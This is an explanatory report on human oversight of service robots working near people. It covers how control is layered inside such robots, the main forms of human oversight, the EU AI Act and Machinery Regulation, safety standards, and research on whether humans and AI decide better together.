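# Human Oversight of Robots Near People: Legal Requirements and the Evidence on Human-Machine Teams

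## What does it mean for a person to oversee a robot?

A service robot does tasks for people outside industrial production, such as cleaning floors, fetching things, delivering parcels or assisting with care. A person oversees one by watching it, or at least being on call, with some way to change what it does or stop it. Manufacturers, care homes and families often rely on this person as a safeguard, and the law sometimes requires one. But "oversight" covers anything from a technician steering the robot by joystick to a manager reading its logs afterwards, and these jobs place very different demands on the person doing them.

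The standard definition of a robot assumes that people will not control it all the time. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot in its robotics vocabulary as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "without human intervention". On this reading, a machine that a person drives entirely by remote control is only a "robotic device". The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, uses a looser definition. Its *Definition Service Robots 2026* includes such devices in a few classes of service robot, such as those for care at home, because care may require limited autonomy or users may prefer it.

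### The layers of control

Several control systems run inside a service robot at once, at very different speeds, and an overseer can reach only some of them.

The lowest layer consists of automatic safety functions, which slow the robot, stop it or limit its force without waiting for a person. A simple example is a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels, but humanoids need more than that. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work concerned physical safety. Recent work has included sensing to predict collisions, mechanisms that give way on contact, and controllers that handle hardware failures and falls.

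Motion control turns a target, such as a position for the gripper, into motor commands, and on a legged robot it also keeps the machine upright. It has to be fast. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Helix, a humanoid control system that adjusts the robot's joints at least a thousand times a second.

Task planning sets the order of a robot's steps, such as picking up a mug, crossing the room and handing it over. Programmers traditionally wrote these sequences by hand, but companies now offer general models for the job. In July 2026, Google presented its latest model as a step change in "task orchestration" (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

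Many recent robots also use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot data to output actions, usually a short batch of future movements at a time. These models are slow by the standards of motion control. The large version of RT-2, the earliest of them, produced one to three outputs a second. In GR00T N1, a later model for humanoids, the part that interprets images and language runs ten times a second and the part that generates movement runs 120 times. Some systems split the work further. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a slow model that picks the next instruction in words and a faster model that carries it out until a success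 detector or a timer triggers a new instruction.

Engineers can place safeguards at each of these levels. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) assigns forbidden goals to the task planner, limits on feasible movement to the motion planner, and collision avoidance and stability to the low-level controller. It warns that a guarantee at one level can fail silently at another. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that the learned models respond too slowly to be the final safeguard, so a fast, separate controller must fill that role. That seems right for collisions, but it is less reassuring when the danger depends on what the robot is carrying. If the robot is carrying boiling water, a force limit will soften a bump but will not prevent burns from a spill.

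A robot's ability to stop for people does not always count as a safety function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models from the Gemini Robotics 1.5 generation that stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Six forms of oversight and one hot drink

Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm is carrying a mug of hot tea across a care-home lounge to a resident. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines a similar errand, with humanoids handing coffee to care-home residents in 2036. Now suppose a visiting child runs out from behind a sofa and across the robot's path. To use round numbers, say the child runs at three metres a second and comes into view three metres from where the two paths cross, which leaves one second. In that second, a kilohertz joint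 controller makes a thousand corrections, the image-and-language part of GR00T N1 produces ten outputs, and RT-2 produces between one and three. The form of oversight determines what a person can do in the same time.

The closest form of oversight is teleoperation, in which a remote operator directly controls the robot's movements, relying on its sensors and a network link. The operator alone must spot the child on a screen, choose between braking and steering, and move the control. If the camera points forward and the child comes from the side, the operator can't see the child. Latency also delays both the picture and the command, leaving less of the one second available in the lounge. Kadam and Parsa list a navigation system, VLingNav, that loses about 100 milliseconds per step to the network alone, a tenth of that time.

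Approval before each action removes the hurry. The robot proposes a step and waits; the overseer looks for something wrong with the proposal and answers yes or no. A care worker who approves "take the tea to the armchair" can check that it is the right resident and that the floor is clear, and can take a minute over it. The child appears afterwards. Catching the child this way would mean approving movements instead of errands, and GR00T N1 generates movements in batches of 16 at 120 a second, so that each batch covers a little over a tenth of a second. Nobody can approve seven of those a second. Approval therefore suits decisions that will still be good ones when the robot acts on them. Security work has many of these. Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026) describes patrol robots that report anomalies and leave the response to people, and a robot dog on trial with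 Nottinghamshire police that enters an armed siege first while officers keep every decision about force. (The piece reads as advocacy, and its claim that the same boundary holds everywhere is broader than its examples.)

Under supervised autonomy, the robot acts by itself while the overseer watches and may redirect or stop it. For most of the day this is easier than driving the robot, but the overseer now has to notice both a child nearby and whether the robot has detected the child. Waiting to see if the robot brakes uses up the time available to intervene, while stepping in whenever somebody walks past makes the robot useless. Redirecting the robot can also be slower than stopping it. Some models, such as Hi Robot in Kadam and Parsa's survey, accept spoken corrections in the middle of a task, but each correction enters at the slow, language-handling level and has to pass through the lower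 levels before it affects the wheels.

When oversight means help at the robot's request, nobody needs to watch until the robot signals that it is stuck. The overseer then has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do, and acts either through the link or by walking over. This works for a shut door or a sleeping resident, because the robot can stand still for several minutes and the only consequence is that the tea cools. It does not work for the running child, because one second is too short to summon anyone, and the robot will not send a request at all if its software has not registered the child. Better prediction might give the overseer a little more time. Google DeepMind shows a model analysing a video of a child near an electrical outlet, where it identifies the shock hazard and puts the last moment for intervention at 3.5 seconds. This is a demonstration on one clip, but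 a warning that includes a deadline would be more useful to an overseer than an alarm alone.

An emergency stop is a control that immediately halts a robot's hazardous motion, so the overseer only decides whether to use it. The overseer still has to notice the danger and reach the control, which is harder when the button is on the back of a robot that has moved away. In *Conversations With The Industry* (2026), a set of interviews published by the law firm Foley Hoag, Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says the old "big red button" has limits once robots leave their cages and move through buildings with less direct supervision.

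Stopping is also not always safe. The wheeled robot in the lounge can brake and stand still, but a hard stop may spill the tea, and the robot would still be holding a hot mug in front of a running child. Stopping is riskier for a humanoid because it must keep balancing. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about lost network connections, and it applies equally to any stop that cuts power to the legs. In a simulation they cite, a walking humanoid under fully remote control tolerated a constant delay of only 3 milliseconds, or 25 milliseconds once engineers moved the urgent part of the controller on board, so a human overseer could not react fast enough to help it balance.

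The last form of oversight is review after the event. Someone reads the log, watches the video and decides what to change. They might put a lid on the mug, lower the robot's speed near the sofa or rule out hot drinks during visiting hours. This can take hours or weeks. Review comes too late to help this child, but it is the only form of oversight that gives a person time to think. It can also reveal near misses that nobody in the room noticed, provided the robot recorded them.

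### Who the overseer is

ISO defines a robot's operator as the "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation". Service robots often have no such person. The International Federation of Robotics defines professional service robots as requiring a trained operator, and consumer robots as requiring none for setup or safe operation. It counts robots for care at home as consumer robots even when a care centre uses them, and treats a professional caregiver without robot training as a layperson. A care centre may therefore have many staff near a robot, none of whom has learned how to handle it.

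The people who might step in differ in what they can see and what they can get their hands on.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Resident in the armchair | The approaching robot, from a low and fixed position; perhaps not the child behind the sofa | The robot by voice; its stop button only at arm's length |
| Care worker | The whole lounge when present, nothing from the next room | Robot, mug and child, if a few steps away |
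| Remote operator | Whatever the cameras cover, slightly late | The robot's controls, for as long as the link holds; nothing else in the room |
| On-site attendant | The robot and its surroundings, if watching is the whole job | The stop control and the people nearby |
| Passer-by or visitor | Perhaps the danger, before anyone else | The robot's body; possibly the stop control, if they can find it |

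The person with the best view of a robot often doesn't control it. A parent in the room may see that the robot is about to hit a child before a remote operator does, and the quickest way to prevent the collision may be to grab the child rather than stop the robot. Only someone in the room can do that. But a remote operator may know far better than anyone there how the robot usually behaves, and can look after robots in buildings where no staff member has time to.

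### What oversight is for

People want an overseer to prevent harm, to get the task done, and to keep someone answerable. These aims are easy to confuse, but in the lounge an overseer can achieve one without the others. An attendant who stops the robot in time may protect the child while the resident goes without tea. A remote operator who frees the robot from a rucked carpet gets the tea delivered but does little for safety. A manager who reviews the video after the child has gone to hospital may establish who set the speed limit, but too late to prevent the injury.

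Answerability causes the most trouble because an organisation can assign it on paper. Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World*, an opinion piece, calls for rules that settle who can stop a machine, what evidence it records and who answers for any harm it does. The person who answers for the harm need not be the one who can stop the machine. If a care home names the worker on shift as the robot's overseer, and that worker is helping someone to the toilet when the child runs out, naming the worker has given the home someone to blame but added no protection. Fiorillo expects hard questions about how to divide responsibility for split-second decisions among manufacturers, programmers, operators and the autonomous systems themselves.

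An overseer who is present, equipped and responsible can still fail by placing too much confidence in the machine. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability in the situation warrants, as when a parent lets a child play in a robot's path because the robot has always stopped for adults. Automation bias means following a machine's advice or action despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, an operator might let the robot proceed because the display reads "path clear", even though the video beside it shows a child. Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes call for, usually because it has worked well so far, as when a care worker stops looking up after two hundred safe deliveries.

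### How autonomous these robots are now

Most robots that work near people today do a narrow job autonomously. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a press release of September 2026, puts 2025 sales at almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024, while sales of robots for care at home came to 536 units, according to the federation's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). The federation works from a sample of suppliers, so the totals are rough, but robots that assist frail people at home are clearly still rare.

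Robots with more general abilities depend more on people. According to the same press release, about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and often require teleoperation. Numbers are rising fast. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the federation counts only machines taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. Rachman and colleagues also call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy". They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day, which explains why owners want someone watching.

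Laboratory results are much more impressive than that, up to a point. Kadam and Parsa report that one model, π0.5, carried out long cleaning tasks in homes that were not in its training data. They also report a simulated benchmark on which two well-known models with success rates above 90% fell to zero when testers moved objects slightly from their usual places. π0.5 did better, but succeeded only 38% of the time on one set of tasks. These were simulated robot arms, and a wheeled robot with a tray may well cope better with such changes. Still, an overseer who has watched a robot cross the same lounge safely for a month has learned less than they might think about what it will do when somebody moves the armchair.

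## What do laws and safety standards require?

The European Union's AI Act includes a detailed duty of human oversight, but after a change made in July 2026, this duty will not apply directly to most service robots. They are covered instead by machinery law, under which the robot itself should detect people and operate safely, with a person as a backup. The main safety standards take a similar approach. In the United States, Japan, China and South Korea, a company can generally sell a service robot without arranging for anyone to watch it, although separate rules apply to streets and pavements.

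### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the wording as of July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do.

The first is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. In the care-home example, the worker should know that the robot's camera cannot see behind the sofa. The second is to stay aware of automation bias, which in the Act covers any over-reliance on a system's output. The third is to interpret that output correctly. If the display shows "path clear", the worker needs to know whether that means nobody is there now or nobody is likely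 to arrive.

The overseer must also be free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This wording suits a recommendation on a screen better than a robot, whose output is often a movement with effects that can't be reversed, such as a spill. Lastly, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to use a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". That condition is hard for a humanoid to meet because it has to keep its balance.

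These duties fall on the provider, usually the manufacturer, rather than on the overseer. The provider must design the system so that a person can do all five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It can build in measures, such as a stop control, or specify measures for the customer to put in place, such as keeping an attendant in the room. Under Article 26, the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A care home that assigns whoever is on shift would probably fail to meet this requirement if the worker had never practised stopping the robot.

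A family has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a woman buys a robot to help her father at home, the law does not require her to learn how to supervise it, so any protection Article 14 gives him has to come from the manufacturer.

Article 14 sets no reaction time and no limit on how many robots one person may oversee. It also does not require anyone to watch continuously, since the oversight measures only have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Its one firm rule about numbers applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces (remote biometric identification). Two competent people must each verify a match before a deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police and border authorities where the law treats it as disproportionate.

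### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

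Robots mostly qualify as high-risk through the second route. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* page, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Products in Section A of Annex I carry the full set of high-risk duties, while those in Section B carry far fewer.

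The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Article 14 does not apply to Section B, so it no longer covers robots through machinery law. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that it drafts itself. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

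Some oversight requirement should therefore return for high-risk machinery. But the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over does not include Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint a competent overseer. If the Commission adds nothing, manufacturers will have to build robots that a trained person can oversee, but EU product law will not require the care home to supply that person. National governments may still set rules to protect people when machinery is in use. Employers also have general duties to their workers, but these leave a gap because residents and visiting children are not workers.

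There are also no harmonised machinery standards on AI yet, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Manufacturers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed compliant. For now, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, where those exist.

### Which robots Article 14 still reaches

The clearest case is a robot that is a medical device and needs an outside check before sale. Toys also stay in Section A, so a robot sold as a toy could qualify if it met both conditions.

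Article 14 also applies to a robot under Annex III when its AI performs one of the listed uses, such as emotion recognition or remote biometric identification. A companion robot that infers a resident's mood from her face may qualify, as may a patrol robot that searches a crowd for particular people. In these cases the oversight duty covers the robot's reading of faces. Its wheels and arm do not become a high-risk system as a result, even though they can injure people.

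Household robots can fall outside both laws. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, and an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner fits that description. Radio equipment remains in Section A of the AI Act's annex, but under the Omnibus a product does not become high-risk if it needs a third-party check only because of risks such as radio interference. It is less clear whether the Machinery Regulation's exclusion covers a humanoid sold to fold laundry and fetch drinks. The regulation does not define "household appliance", and a machine strong enough to lift a person seems to fit the exclusion less well than an appliance such as a toaster.

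Much will depend on what counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers any component that either serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. AI used only for convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. In the lounge, the software that detects people is a safety component, but the software that makes small talk is not. The task planner is harder to classify. Its purpose is to get the tea delivered, but a bad plan could send boiling water past a child, so the second half of the definition seems to cover it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples, but they date from May, before the Omnibus changed the definition.

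A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before August 2028. It will also lead to arguments about whether software updates count as significant changes, since a new control model can change a robot's behaviour more than a new arm would.

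The Omnibus also relaxed a training duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It governs how manufacturers design and build machines and has specific rules for "autonomous mobile machinery". These are mobile machines with a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A wheeled robot that carries tea across a lounge by itself appears to fit this definition.

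Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function. The regulation defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. The function must only let the supervisor start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The device must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to run unless the function is active.

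That last rule requires something closer to being on call than to watching constantly. The system has to be switched on, but the supervisor may be looking at something else, because the surveillance is by definition not permanent.

The supervisor may send orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. This rule seems poorly drafted. It makes sense for starting a robot, but read literally, it also covers stopping one. A supervisor whose video had failed could not use the supervisory function to stop the robot, even though that is when they would most want to. Other provisions reduce the danger by requiring that a failed connection not create a hazard and that an emergency stop be available at all times.

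The regulation requires an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out a remote order, so collision safety does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. A care-home lounge cannot be fenced off from its residents, so a robot there has to detect a running child without the remote supervisor's help.

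Teleoperation comes under separate rules for remote-controlled machinery. The machine must stop automatically and at once if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a signal confirming the link does not arrive within a set time. When any machine loses its network connection, nothing it is holding may fall or fly out. The tea robot's gripper must therefore keep hold of the mug when the Wi-Fi drops.

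Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can find and reach quickly. It must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating further risks, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Under the regulation, emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a manufacturer cannot address a collision risk just by fitting an emergency stop and telling staff to be alert. Two exceptions matter for service robots. A machine needs no emergency stop if the device would not lessen the risk, which the maker of a two-legged robot might try to argue. The rule also does not cover the travelling function of mobile machines, which has its own braking requirements, so it applies to the tea robot's arm but not to its wheels.

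The ergonomics rules require designers to avoid monitoring that "requires lengthy concentration" and to limit the need for operators to intervene. A robot that is safe only while a worker watches it constantly would be hard to reconcile with either requirement.

### Robots whose behaviour changes

The Machinery Regulation also sets rules for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some degree of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the ways the manufacturer intends. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. Neither the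 machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

These requirements help an overseer in ways that a stop button does not. For example, a robot restricted to carrying tea cannot start carrying soup on its own, even if it has carried tea well. The records also support review after a near miss, but the regulation requires them so that compliance can be shown to the authorities on request, and it gives the care home no right to read them. Where relevant, designers must also make the robot communicate what it plans to do and why, in a form that operators can follow.

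Safety components that use self-evolving machine learning must take the strictest route to market, which requires an outside body. Machinery with such systems built in must do the same, but only for those systems. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning in use clearly qualifies. Many vision-language-action models learn before sale and then stay fixed until the manufacturer sends an update, and it is debatable whether a safety function built on one of these qualifies. The answer determines whether an outside body examines the robot and, through the AI Act's two conditions, whether its AI is high-risk.

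### Robots that are medical devices

A rehabilitation exoskeleton or a surgical robot is usually a medical device because its maker intends it for a medical purpose, whereas a robot that brings tea in the same hospital is not. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 contains no general duty of human oversight like Article 14 of the AI Act. Its closest requirements are that manufacturers reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking account of users' training and surroundings, and that devices monitoring a patient's vital signs have alarms. Its rules are based on the assumption that a clinician or a patient is using the device, and they do not specify what that person must be able to do when the device acts by itself.

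Under medical device law, a device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements wherever these are more specific than the medical device requirements. From January 2027, the machinery requirements are those in the new Machinery Regulation, so its rules on emergency stops and lost connections can apply to a rehabilitation robot.

Article 14 would fill the remaining gap in August 2028, but only for devices that need an outside check. Most medical devices in the lowest risk class do not need one. That class usually includes electric wheelchairs and patient hoists, so Article 14 might not cover an AI-driven version of either, even when it carries a frail person.

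In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of medical device law that would move medical devices to Section B as well. The Omnibus took machinery out of Section A but left medical devices there. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both adopt it. If they do, Article 14 will stop applying directly to medical robots. Machinery law has a deadline for replacement rules, and the final text would need to set one for medical devices too if patients are to keep the protection.

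The European Union's Omnibus also provides a narrower route to the same result. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it can limit for Section A products because their own laws already offer equal protection. Medical device law has no oversight duty, so limiting the AI Act's oversight duty (Article 14) on that ground would be hard to justify.

### What the safety standards ask for

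Standards are voluntary in principle, but manufacturers use them to show that they have met the law, and buyers and insurers often require them. The main standard for robots near the public is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as wearable supports, and machines that carry people. It excludes medical devices. ISO has been preparing a second edition that covers service robots generally, so the edition named on a certificate is worth checking.

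ISO 13482 distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which the robot triggers itself when its sensors detect a hazard. It also covers stability, limits on speed and force, and the sensing of people and obstacles. The manufacturer must show that each safety function is reliable enough for the risk it controls. The standard gives no single force that is safe for every body, so it relies heavily on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

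ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is written for industrial robots, so a care home should be wary of a supplier who offers it as proof of safety. It is still the best source of figures, such as the speed limit of 250 millimetres a second when a technician works close to a robot in its slow manual mode. While the technician has local control, the robot must not be started from anywhere else. Remotely operated service robots need the same protection against two people giving commands at once.

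The 2025 revision also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers. ISO/TS 15066 suggested a maximum sustained force of 65 newtons on the face and 140 newtons on the hand. These limits came from pain tests on healthy adults, so they are of little use in judging what is safe for an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones, who may fall after even a gentle push.

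UL 3300, a standard for the United States and Canada, deals more specifically with service robots. It covers robots used for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, including those in homes and shops. It addresses fire, electric shock, moving parts, instability and collisions with people.

All of these standards fit wheeled robots better than legged ones. Under the usual engineering rules for machines, an emergency stop cuts the power, either immediately or after a controlled stop. Either way, a humanoid may fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO's draft standard 25785-1 is meant to address this problem for robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. But the draft is for industrial robots, so a humanoid in a care home will still need a separate standard even after ISO publishes this one.

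### The United States and East Asia

The United States has no general law that requires human oversight of robots, and no federal agency approves ordinary service robots before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots, so it relies mainly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical robots before sale. Regulators act mostly after something has gone wrong, and they let a robot's owner choose who oversees it.

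Japan relies heavily on standards and certification. It was an early supporter of ISO 13482, and in 2014 a Panasonic care bed that converts into a wheelchair became one of the first products certified to it. Japan also developed a national standard for organisations that run robot services, which became the basis for ISO 31101 in 2023. ISO 31101 covers safety management in the service itself, including staff roles and training. It therefore addresses the duty that may be missing from European machinery law, but compliance is voluntary.

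China has adopted ISO 13482 as a recommended national standard, and in late 2025 its industry ministry set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots. South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision. The high-impact areas it lists include health care and medical devices, so the duty could apply to a medical robot, but a cleaning robot does not count as high-impact merely because it works near people.

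### Four demands that people often confuse

A supplier that claims its robot has "human oversight" may mean any of the first three things below, and the law treats them very differently.

| Demand | Where it applies | Who has to act | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can stop the robot | AI Act Article 14 for high-risk systems; the Machinery Regulation, with exceptions; ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 | The manufacturer | Nobody is near the control, or nobody notices the danger in time |
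| A person is watching | No general rule. AI Act Article 26 requires a competent overseer but not constant attention; the Machinery Regulation requires an active supervisory function on some machines | The organisation that runs the robot, where Article 26 applies; otherwise often nobody | The overseer is busy elsewhere, or sees the danger and cannot reach the robot |
| A person approves actions | The AI Act's two-person check for remote biometric identification; no general rule for robot movements | The organisation that runs the robot | The situation changes between the approval and the movement |
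| The robot makes itself safe | The Machinery Regulation's rules on detecting people and performing safety functions; ISO 13482; the force limits in ISO 10218 | The manufacturer | The sensors miss someone, or the danger is one that braking cannot remove, such as hot tea |

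## Do people and AI systems decide better together than alone?

On average, people decide better with an AI system's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. This matters for oversight because letting a person overrule a machine only helps if the person improves on the machine's decisions. Most of the experiments tested people at screens with time to think, so the results apply more to a care worker who approves a robot's plan than to one who has a second to stop the robot.

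### What the main meta-analysis found

The result comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together did the same task. Many experiments had several conditions or ways of scoring, so the analysis uses 370 separate comparisons.

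The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. To put the results on one scale, the researchers used an effect size, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores on a 100-point test had a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 would put the teams 2.3 points behind. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

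Synergy means that the team beats the better of the two partners working alone. Teams fell short of this on average, scoring −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Augmentation means only that the team beats the person alone, and teams did achieve this on average, scoring 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). The augmentation figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for synergy.

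An early draft of the *Nature Human Behaviour* article called augmentation "weak synergy". In the article's published *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer objected that Google and Word also help people perform better, and nobody calls that synergy. The researchers changed the name. The distinction between augmentation and synergy matters when reading a sales brochure, because a supplier could truthfully claim that care workers miss fewer falls with its robot's alerts than without them, even if the robot alone would miss fewer still.

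The average covers very different results for different kinds of task. These are the synergy figures that Vaccaro and colleagues report for the main groups:

| Group | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
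| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| Choosing between two options | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Choosing among several categories | 180 | +0.11 | −0.17 to +0.39 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Overseeing a robot mostly involves making decisions, often between stopping it and letting it continue. Human-AI teams did badly on tasks with two options, but the number of options may not be the cause, because the researchers tested each feature separately and the tasks differed in many other ways.

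The biggest factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows this because it used the same set-up and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, higher than either achieved alone.

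Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. This hypothesis fits the bird result, which simply averaging the two partners could not produce. It also suggests that an overseer's value depends on the task. A care worker may be worse than the tea robot at steering between chairs but much better at knowing which resident should not have a hot drink today.

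### Does the result hold for newer AI?

The 2024 data gave some reason to think the problem was fading. Synergy was −0.56 in studies from 2020 and −0.47 in those from 2021, then 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 show no overall effect in either direction. Synergy also differed by type of AI. It was −0.59 for teams using simple models and −0.02 for those using deep learning, the family of methods behind most current robot software.

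Newer experiments have not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The 420 papers they collected hardly overlap with the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) and remained negative, at −0.20, after they removed eight experiments with unusual results.

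The new figures warrant some caution. Only 54 of more than 450 experiments also tested the AI alone, so the synergy estimate rests on a small and perhaps unusual group. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and copying of numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the first agent's screening decisions and 83% of its decisions on which papers to include. The same three people led both analyses, so an outside team has yet to repeat the work.

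Individual experiments can still find that people and AI do better together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, which used a standard ordering algorithm. They did about 10% better than the better of two alternatives: people with only the algorithm, or the language model with the algorithm but no person. People normally place stock orders repeatedly and can see from sales how the last one turned out, which may have helped them learn when to take the advice.

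### Why a second judge can make things worse

A worked calculation shows how a competent overseer can lower a team's accuracy. Suppose a robot takes the right action 95% of the time. Its overseer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct actions. The team is then right in this share of cases:

0.95(1 − w) + 0.05c

If a robot acts correctly 95% of the time, an overseer who corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct actions adds 0.05c to that rate and subtracts 0.95w. The team therefore does better than the robot alone only when w is below c/19. An overseer who catches every error improves the result only by wrongly overriding fewer than one in 19 of the robot's correct actions. For an overseer who catches half the errors, the limit is one in 38.

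At 99% reliability, the limit drops to c/99. The table applies the same calculation to an overseer who catches half of all errors across 10,000 actions, which is a day's work for the robot in Rachman and colleagues' example.

| Robot's reliability | Errors | Errors the overseer corrects | Wrong overrides must stay below | As a share of correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.6% |
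| 95% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05% |

Suppose an overseer catches half of a robot's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct actions. If the robot alone is right 95% of the time, the team is right 95.6% of the time. If the manufacturer then sends an update that makes the robot right 99% of the time, the team improves to 97.5%, which is worse than the robot alone. The overseer's judgement is as good as before, but there are now fewer errors to catch and more correct actions to wrongly override.

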